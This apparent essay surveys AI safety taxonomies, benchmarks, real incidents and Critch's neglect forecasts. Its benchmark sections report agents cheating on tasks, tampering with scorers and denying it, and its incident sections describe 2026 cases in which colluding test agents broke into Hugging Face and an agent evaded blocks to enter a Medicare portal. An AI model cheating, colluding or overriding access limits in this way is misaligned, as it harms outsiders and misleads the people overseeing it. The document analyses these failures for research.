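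OpenAI released Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe exploration, in 2019, and Dario Amodei was one of its three authors. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its simulated robots, which include a car and a four-legged "Doggo". Each robot has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, and the software records safety violations separately from the reward. Safe exploration is much easier to score this way than side effects are, because the designer has already decided what is dangerous.

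People still use some of these tests. The 2026 study of danger signals ran agents on five of the gridworlds, giving them written descriptions of each grid. It also added text versions of the same dilemmas set in office work, such as moving a database. OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym, but other researchers released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. It is harder to find anyone still using SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley had planned to extend it to other safety problems, but by then language models were attracting most of the attention, and SafeLife's agents, which are trained on grids of coloured cells, have little in common with chatbots.

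### Tests for the 2021 headings

Some headings in the 2021 list described problems that already had benchmarks. Two of the list's four authors, Hendrycks and Steinhardt, had helped to build ImageNet-A (2019), a set of photographs that are unusually hard for image classifiers, and ETHICS (2020), which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations.

Hendrycks worked on three later tests. MACHIAVELLI (2023) uses text adventure games to measure how often a model seeks power or does harm. HarmBench (2024) covers 410 kinds of harmful request. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP (2024), tests knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, which the 2021 list covered only indirectly. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, was made by other researchers and came out in the same month as the list.

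These tests are weak evidence that the 2021 list persuaded anyone new, because the people who wrote it built many of the tests themselves and could have done so without publishing it.

### Safety scores and general capability

Hendrycks was also the senior author of *Safetywashing*, which examined whether such tests measure safety. If larger and better-trained models automatically score higher on a "safety" test, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

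They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the results on a common scale, and found the weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination explained about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, this is

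*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Scores published by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, make a convenient small example. GPQA is a graduate-level science exam, and stands in here for general capability. AgentHarm tests how far an agent will go in carrying out harmful tasks, with higher scores for safer models. These are the five models with the best GPQA scores in their comparison:

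| Model | GPQA | Rank | AgentHarm safety | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3 | 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.0 | 4 | 0.51 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 5 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so *ρ* = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7, and safety seems to rise with capability. But *ρ* falls to −0.03 with the addition of a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest safety score, 0.89, despite scoring only 30.4 on GPQA. Since one model can change *ρ* this much, a correlation based on so few models means very little.

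Ren and colleagues tested enough models to get a steadier result. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low, while ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| Area | Test | Correlation with capability | Built with a 2021 author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | No |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | Yes |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | Yes |
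| Flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 | No |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | No |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 | No |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 | No |
| Robustness to misleading text | ANLI | 0.82 | No |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three attacks using HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 | Yes |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 | Yes |
| Social bias | Three tests | −0.37 to 0.33 | No |

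About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often did not. More capable models were better at recognising a moral problem but also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because their results often contradicted plausible arguments. In image recognition, for instance, the correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for ImageNet-A but −0.42 for a test using images deliberately altered to fool the model.

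The choice of score also matters. Two common measures of calibration, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error, use the same answers, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

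As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low or negative correlation does not make a test good. WMDP's correlation is negative almost by design, because a model counts as safer when it answers fewer questions correctly, so a model that knew nothing would score very well.

Their verdict on scalable oversight is less convincing. GPQA's questions were meant to be hard enough for experiments in which people supervise a system that knows more than they do. The natural measure of oversight is how much a given method improves the supervisors' accuracy. Ren and colleagues instead correlated capability with the models' own accuracy on the questions. They are right that researchers can pass off better exam results as progress on oversight, but they did not show that oversight itself improves with capability.

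One could also object that a safety method should be judged by comparing the same model with and without it, not by comparing different models. Ren and colleagues reply that people who use benchmarks tend to ignore such rules. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had meant that part as an ordinary question-answering comparison.

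Later studies mostly support the idea that the relationship between safety and general ability depends on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model had more general knowledge (*r* = −0.47), but the relationship nearly disappeared (*r* = −0.03) once the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average.

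Wang and colleagues examined tests for agents and found that more capable models did better on ordinary customer-service tasks (*ρ* = 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (*ρ* = −0.44). With seven models, Wang and colleagues had also seen a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks (*ρ* = −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (*ρ* = 0.02).

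A model could do well on R-Judge without any judgement. The benchmark asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and scores them with *F₁*, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are correct. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets *F₁* = 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

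### A hazard list made for testing

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that runs speed tests for AI hardware and software. Its safety working group wanted a benchmark first and needed a taxonomy to organise it. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the group judged existing taxonomies unsuitable for this purpose and made its own.

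The new taxonomy sorts dangerous requests and answers by subject into 13 categories of hazard, which the group defines as a source of potential harm. Examples include violent crime, hate, and suicide and self-harm. None of the five problems of 2016 appears, because a company choosing a chatbot cares more about whether it will help someone build a bomb than about the technical cause. Vidgen and colleagues wrote for developers, businesses that buy models, and regulators, whereas the earlier lists were written to attract researchers.

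Version 0.5 had tests for seven of the 13 categories. The group generated 43,090 prompts from templates to represent typical, malicious and vulnerable adult users chatting in English. Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to use this preliminary version to judge whether a model was safe. They also worried that developers might train models on the published prompts, and considered keeping part of later versions secret.

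Ready-made prompts are cheap to run and easy to score, and have become the usual way to test safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 covered only known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result was a simple pass or failure rate.

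Similar pass rates can come with very different risks. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a model fails in use by multiplying the share of requests it fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. One model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones, but its estimated rate of failure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These estimates ignore severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones.

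### Measuring cheating in 2026

Reward hacking was listed in a 2016 taxonomy, and a toy test for it followed in 2017. A public scoreboard covering 20 models was added in December 2026. It is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 safety benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, the AI security testing company behind the tracker, keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data.

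*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings. Gray Swan runs each version five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between the leaders mean little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

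Cheating is harder to excuse in a modern agent than in the gridworld agent with the bucket on its head, which had only a faulty reward to go by. A language model can read in plain English what the user wants.

Gray Swan's definition is also broader than the 2016 heading. It includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Amodei and colleagues would probably have called this a side effect. The benchmark's overall score therefore combines two of the 2016 problems.

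Cheating is hard to count because someone has to notice it. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search agents' records for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats these figures as lower bounds, since the language model may miss some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, which avoids the need for a judge.

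### Problems without a usable benchmark

The 13 problems compared earlier across seven taxonomies now differ greatly in how well anyone can measure them.

| Problem | State of measurement |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Toy worlds; partly covered by tests of cheating |
| Reward hacking | Public comparisons of current agents |
| Oversight of work that is hard to check | Question sets for experiments, but no standard score for oversight |
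| Safe exploration | Good tests for simulated robots |
| Distributional shift | Many tests, but safety benchmarks seldom use them |
| Wrong goal from a correct objective | No established benchmark |
| Resisting shutdown or correction | A gridworld and scattered tests of newer models |
| Interpretability | No established benchmark when Ren and colleagues looked in 2024 |
| Misuse | Many tests |
| Several interacting systems | Few tests |
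| Fairness | Many tests |
| Policy | None; it is not a property of a model |
| Societal resilience | None; it is not a property of a model |

Interpretability has more conference papers than any other safety subject, so neglect cannot explain the gap there. Explanations of what happens inside a model are hard to score because a researcher would need to know already what happens inside it, and nobody does. Model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, offer a way around this because the researcher knows what a good method should find, but conference papers on them are rare.

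It is hard to measure whether a system has learned a wrong goal from a correct objective. If a robot drops rubbish by the window, a test can record the mistake but not whether the robot had learned to head for the window or couldn't work properly in an unfamiliar office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" excluded misuse and fairness in 2016, yet both now have many benchmarks, because a researcher can type in a request and grade the reply. Ease of scoring seems to have affected which problems got benchmarks more than inclusion in the 2016 list did.

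Neglect is a better explanation for the shortage of tests with several interacting systems. Such tests were hard to build as gridworlds in 2017, but researchers can now run large groups of language-model agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used this approach to study cheating.

Assessing policy and societal resilience would require other kinds of evidence, such as emergency exercises or records of how quickly hospitals recover from attacks. Records of real events would also help check existing benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the number of agent safety benchmarks grew from two in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, and that nobody had validated their results against data on real incidents.

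## What real failures show

Benchmark designers choose which situations to test, so their results tend to stay within the categories they started with. Accidents are a more independent check on the taxonomies. If the taxonomies describe the main ways AI systems do harm, investigators of real failures should often find the causes that the taxonomies list.

### Two crashes, a contest and a cancer adviser

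In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that matched three of the five problems on the 2016 list (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight). Both worked at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. They posted the paper online in 2024, but its newest references are from 2020, so they probably wrote it around then, well before ChatGPT.

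Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes to illustrate the problem of safe exploration. In May 2016, the month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Both companies collected data on public roads to improve their software, so Raji and Dobbe regard the cars as products being tested in public and think their makers should have expected them to fail.

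News coverage focused on what the software had missed. Uber's did not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish the white side of the lorry from the sky. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigated both crashes, was more concerned with the people around the software. Uber's operator, who was in the car to take over in an emergency, was distracted by a phone throughout the trip. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, which the NTSB attributed to an "inadequate safety culture".

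In Florida the driver could have overridden Autopilot but did not react. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as a key cause. It also found that judging the driver's attention from contact with the steering wheel, as Autopilot did, was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. Safety researchers who study interruption usually ask whether a machine will let a person stop it, which was not the problem here.

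The cases fit the heading only loosely, because neither car was experimenting to learn, as the robot with the wet mop was. Failing to distinguish a lorry from the sky looks more like distributional shift, one of the two problems Raji and Dobbe did not examine.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest in which Netflix asked outsiders to improve its recommendations and gave them data about its subscribers' viewing. Subscribers sued over the exposure of private records, and Netflix cancelled a later contest. The harm came from the company's decision to release the data, not from a recommendation system. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the later contest if American law did not protect video records unusually well. They note that companies have hardly changed what they do in response to screen addiction, which carries less legal risk.

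They also want side effects to include harms done in building a system, such as collecting photos of millions of people to train face recognition, or paying workers badly to label disturbing images. Amodei and colleagues explicitly left privacy to others, so the Netflix case is better evidence against that exclusion than against their account of side effects.

The example given for scalable oversight is Watson, an IBM system that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hoped would advise doctors on treatment. The project cost the hospital $62 million over five years and ended without any doctor trusting Watson enough to use it on a patient. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and Watson's advice was often too general to be useful.

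Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not respond to surprising evidence. In their example, American regulators approved a new cancer drug after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases would barely change a system that learns from large numbers of examples. This is a real limitation of machine learning, but it cannot explain what happened in Houston, because Raji and Dobbe date the drug to 2018 and the hospital had already broken with IBM by 2017.

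They end with three recommendations. Safety researchers should study everyday engineering mistakes, including those in testing and maintenance, as well as flaws in a system's theoretical design. They should draw their problems from real cases and keep checking them against new ones. They should also consider everyone a system affects, not only whether it did what its designer intended, and give those people a way to object.

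One reply is that a research agenda need not cover every cause of an accident. Research on cracks in aircraft wings is useful even if pilot fatigue causes more crashes. No advance in reinforcement learning would have made Uber's managers check on their operators, but Amodei and colleagues were listing problems for machine learning researchers, who can do little about a company's culture.

The reply is weaker for technical remedies that depend on people, such as a system that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The Florida crash suggests that someone who has come to trust a machine may not be ready to help in time. A researcher who tests such a system with an attentive supervisor will overestimate how well it works.

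### How the AI Incident Database assigns causes

Four well-known cases cannot show how often management or overreliance is to blame. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems in use, covers many more cases. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how the database's annotators work out what went wrong when the company involved has not explained it.

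An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which press reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose to infer what technology the system probably used. The purpose and technology together suggest the likely technical causes. One possible cause is "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and what the system learned is no longer true. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and link it to the passage that supports it. They can also add new causes, which builds the list from real incidents, much as Raji and Dobbe wanted.

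By November 2022 the annotators had labelled 41 incidents, or 12.4 per cent of the database. They gave each incident an average of 1.2 purposes, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 causes, and marked just over half of all labels as "potential". The cause labels are probably less certain than the labels overall, because a system's purpose is usually obvious. If the annotators were sure of every purpose, they were sure of only about 39 per cent of the technology and cause labels.

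The method can also spread mistakes. If one annotator wrongly blames biased data for a translation error, the next person to label such an error will find that guess among the earlier cases and may repeat it.

The scheme is also limited to technical causes. An annotator could record that Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, but would have no label for the fact that managers rarely checked on operators. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and planned to add other perspectives. CSET's scheme covers the type and severity of harm and the groups affected, but includes only a few broad causes.

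Uneven reporting is harder to fix. Aviation has a long history of mandatory incident reports, but AI developers had no such duty when Pittaras and McGregor wrote, so the database depended on what became public. A death on a city street makes the news, while a hospital whose software gives slightly worse advice every day may never appear in the database. Researchers can therefore use the records to prove that a kind of failure happens and to study its details, but they cannot tell how common it is, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many similar systems ran without trouble.

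Growth in the number of entries is just as hard to interpret. Judging from the 2022 figures, the database held about 330 incidents then. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists a June 2026 breach of an Australian health portal as number 1707. AI may have become more dangerous, but many more people were also using it, and more journalists were writing about it. The portal entry is dated 18 June, but the public didn't learn of the breach until September, so anyone who counted June's incidents in July would have missed it.

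### Sexual deepfakes and vulnerable users

Harms from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of the vocabulary because the early taxonomies predate the systems involved. One is the sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. By July 2026 it was one of Casper and Mindermann's priorities for policymakers.

When a model produces such a picture on request, it may be working as it was built to. Amodei and colleagues would have called this abuse, which they excluded. Later papers covered misuse but often focused on larger dangers. Shah and colleagues, for instance, limited their plan to incidents that significantly harm humanity, and a fake picture of one teenager falls far below that threshold, however badly it affects her. Anwar and colleagues had a heading for malicious use, but they wrote about language models, not image generators. Tegmark and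 colleagues did include watermarks for AI-generated images in 2025, but a watermark does little to help a victim whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

Casper and Mindermann see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles, so it would be wrong to blame this harm mainly on a gap in the research agenda. A company that knows how to block these images but does not has a problem closer to Uber's than to any of the five problems of 2016.

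Harm to vulnerable chatbot users is different because no one has to intend it. Someone in distress confides in a flattering chatbot, which agrees with things it should question. The 2016 list already included the cause, reward hacking, but Amodei and colleagues underestimated the harm because they expected little from systems that only give advice.

The early lists also didn't account for differences between users. A flattering reply that is harmless to one person may reinforce another's delusion. The 2024 hazard list by Vidgen and colleagues came closest, since it included a category for suicide and self-harm and its tests simulated vulnerable users. But those tests used prompts generated from templates, which poorly represent someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for months.

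Low failure rates are not very reassuring at this scale. Yu and colleagues estimated that one model's failure rate on self-harm was 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answered a billion queries a day would fail 10,000 times a day. As with the Tesla driver, the outcome also depends on how much the person has come to rely on the system, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

### The Hugging Face break-in

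In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, says the experiments began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents were supposed to work independently on a very difficult hacking test. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack.

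Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research had six days to investigate. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* calls the episode a "reward hacking" operation.

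The 2016 list therefore had the right name for what the agents were doing but didn't cover how they did it together, because every example in it concerns a single system. Critch and Krueger came closer in 2020. Their scheme would class this as one person (here, OpenAI) failing to control several systems, but they offered no research directions for that category. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues made the safety of groups of agents one of their 18 challenges and mentioned collusion.

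The later taxonomies also don't fit the setting well. Tegmark and colleagues treated testing mainly as a way to measure danger before a system's release, but here the danger came from the test itself, and the victim was a company that had no part in it. Two older ideas fit better: safe exploration, which later lists dropped, and the "containers" that Russell and colleagues discussed in 2015.

### The Medicare portal breach

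The Australian breach began with a much more ordinary task, research into public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team gave an internal model this task on 18 June 2026. The agent got around repeated blocks and entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

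Officials had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics. He was much more critical of how long OpenAI had taken to report the breach.

Documents released to parliament show delays in detecting and reporting the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates it to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a very large number of past runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The email went to a public tip address, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned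 of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Information Age also reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Amodei and colleagues could have classed the breach as a side effect. The agent had a harmless goal, and whoever set the task presumably didn't think to tell it to stay out of other people's servers. The breach may fit even better under mild optimisation, Taylor and colleagues' heading for systems that stop at good enough, because a report on medical spending would have been perfectly useful without the files the agent had no permission to get.

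Shah and colleagues' scheme would classify the breach as misalignment if the agent "knew" it was causing unintended harm, and as a mistake otherwise. The repeated blocks are some evidence that it knew, but software also blocks people for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic. In either case, the actual harm was far below the scheme's threshold for severity.

The official response focused mostly on institutions. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a regulator that can enforce penalties. The government also said new laws would prepare the way for independent evaluation of AI models. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", with deadlines. Another concerns a possible offence of failing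 to prevent such incidents.

The Queenslander says the government released the review's findings as well as its recommendations. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian, says it released only the recommendations. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell how far the review blamed the model, its missing safeguards or the people who ran it. Raji and Dobbe could make that distinction for Uber and Tesla because the NTSB published its findings.

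### Categories that existed beforehand

For each case, the table compares the 2016 list with the closest category in another taxonomy published before it happened. The table leaves out the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out in July, after the Medicare breach and in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | In the 2016 list? | Closest category elsewhere | What that category missed |
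|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Excluded, as abuse | Malicious use (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) | Models that generate images |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | Partly, as reward hacking | Suicide and self-harm (Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) | Harm that builds up over long conversations |
| Hugging Face break-in | Partly, as reward hacking | Safety of groups of agents (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) | Danger to outsiders from a test |
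| Medicare portal breach | Partly, as a side effect | Misalignment (Shah and colleagues, 2025) | Telling the victim promptly |

Every case fit an existing category, but that is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. People were making sexual deepfakes years before 2024, so Anwar and colleagues were not predicting anything in the first row. Headings such as malicious use and misalignment are also broad enough to fit almost any harm once it has happened. A stricter test is whether someone who read the heading beforehand would have looked for this particular failure. Agent collusion does well on that test. Malicious use does badly, because a reader in 2024 could easily have spent years on biological weapons and never thought about school photographs.

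The last row comes closest to a real gap. Tegmark and colleagues made only a brief request in 2025 for quick coordination after incidents, and Casper and Mindermann called for shared incident reports in July 2026. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach within weeks of that call, and the company told Australia about a month after recording it.

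## What forecasts of neglect and expert surveys show

Investigators can study a failure only after it has done harm, but researchers choosing thesis topics and funders choosing projects have to judge in advance which problems are getting too little work. Several groups have published such judgements since 2020, and enough time has passed to check the earliest.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch made the most specific forecast in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), five months after he and David Krueger published ARCHES. He rated ten research areas on a scale out of 10 for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He also scored how helpful work in each area would be for preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. He called all the scores "entirely subjective".

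Critch used "neglect" to mean a lack of technical progress relative to the amount he thought necessary, not a lack of "buzz". A fashionable subject can therefore still get a high neglect score, although excitement about it can lead to progress later by drawing people in.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Forecast, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
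| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected every area to become less neglected, with the average neglect score falling from 6.5 in 2015 to 4.6 in 2020 and 2.8 in 2030. He predicted the largest drops after 2020, four points each, in interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and a drop of only one point in agent foundations.

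Critch's reasons were mostly commercial. He thought companies would invest in interpretability because developers work faster when they understand their own systems. They would pay for robustness because they need it before they can release a product, and advertisers had always wanted to learn people's preferences. Agent foundations had no similar commercial demand. Critch estimated that MIRI made about half of the world's progress on it, and academic research on it had hardly grown.

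He also set a high standard for how much progress agent foundations needed. Suppose AI systems carry out an operation a million times, and a single failure could be catastrophic. To be even 55 per cent sure that every operation will be safe, one has to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each, because 0.9999994 raised to the power of a million is about 0.55.

Critch scored only areas where groups were already publishing results, which excluded the most neglected problems, those nobody was working on. His table does not include misuse or societal resilience. One commenter, Koen Holtman, noted that corrigibility (making systems accept correction and shutdown) was also missing and thought it deserved a higher priority than it was getting.

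### The forecast and the conference papers

Silva and Oduro counted conference papers from 2020 to 2025, roughly the first half of Critch's forecast period. Six of Critch's ten areas roughly match one of their categories, counting those for AI ethics.

| Critch's area | Neglect, 2020 | Forecast, 2030 | Nearest category in the count | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 2 | Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 |
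| Interpretability | 6 | 2 | Interpretability | 761 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 0 | Alignment training | 398 |
| Accountability | 7 | 5 | Accountability and transparency, plus auditing | 372 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 7 | Agent foundations | 37 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | Multi-agent safety | 19 |

The forecast seems accurate for the first five. Interpretability has about 20 times as many papers as agent foundations, which Critch expected to remain the most neglected area. Fairness has almost five times as many papers as accountability and auditing combined, which fits his expectation that accountability would lag behind.

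Critch expected the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together, to disappear. The count of only 19 papers on multi-agent safety does not show that he was wrong, because the two headings cover different work. Research on multi-agent learning mostly makes groups of agents more capable, and Critch thought companies would use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Most such papers would count as general machine learning, and Silva and Oduro do not report how many there were.

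Critch expected the field to grow because interacting agents give one another useful training, but he doubted that it would become "more civic-minded" by default. By July 2026 OpenAI could launch tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments, yet there were very few conference papers on how to keep such groups safe. Critch's single score of 0 combines growth in the capability with growth in research on its dangers, so a funder who read only the table could easily conclude that multi-agent safety needed no help.

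Paper counts are an imperfect check on these scores because they measure activity, whereas Critch compared progress with need. Suppose a field had 40 per cent of the results it needed in 2020. If it doubled its results by 2030 while more capable models quadrupled the need, it would have only 20 per cent, and would be more neglected despite the extra papers. The two measures can differ widely. Interpretability and the much smaller subject of monitoring already made up 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020, yet Critch gave interpretability a 6 for neglect that year.

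The counts also miss more work in some fields than in others. A field that depends on MIRI for half of its progress probably publishes much of its work outside the main conferences. Silva and Oduro counted explanations of narrow models as reliability research, so their figure for interpretability leaves out some work that Critch would have included. The forecast period has four years left.

### Objections from Christiano and Shah

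Critics mostly disputed the helpfulness scores. Their objections also matter for neglect, because how much progress a field needs depends on how much good that progress would do. Critch had given robustness and preference learning 1 out of 10 each for helpfulness, arguing that advances in them would mainly let companies release powerful systems sooner.

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, suggested that companies weigh several qualities when deciding whether to release a system. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 5 to 7, the company can release the product when its speed reaches 3 instead of 5. The product arrives sooner but is also more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that one can treat it as the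 only factor. Companies would then wait for the same reliability in either case, and the research would only bring the release date forward.

Critch had also called alignment research generally unhelpful for preventing extinction. Christiano answered that AI systems might become much more competent than people while trying to do things nobody wants, and that letting developers control what systems try to do would directly reduce this danger. He argued that methods for aligning a system with one person could also be used to align one with a company or a government, and that systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He asked which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce.

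Critch argued that giving everyone more powerful assistants would not automatically make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see how the systems worked and judge whether they were beneficial and fair. He estimated that failures at this societal level posed more risk than individual systems at odds with their users or creators.

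Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, argued that Critch's goal depended on the research areas Critch had ranked lowest. Critch hoped researchers would anticipate what the public and governments would one day demand of AI, and show in advance that companies could meet those demands. Shah expected most of the demands to be for a property that is hard to define, such as fairness. A developer would have to work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training step is close to preference learning, and the last step is robustness.

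Shah attributed the disagreement to different views of the relative size of the risks. Critch thought commercial incentives would largely solve robustness and preference learning, but that governance would be much harder. Shah was more optimistic about governance.

Later chatbots that flattered users are some evidence for both sides. Critch had warned that companies would use preference learning to understand customers just well enough to make products they want to use, and flattering chatbots fit that description. But flattery also shows that a company can have strong commercial reasons to learn what users want and still train a system on the wrong signal. If so, Critch's score of 1 for the neglect of preference learning in 2020 was probably too low.

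### The 2025 expert survey

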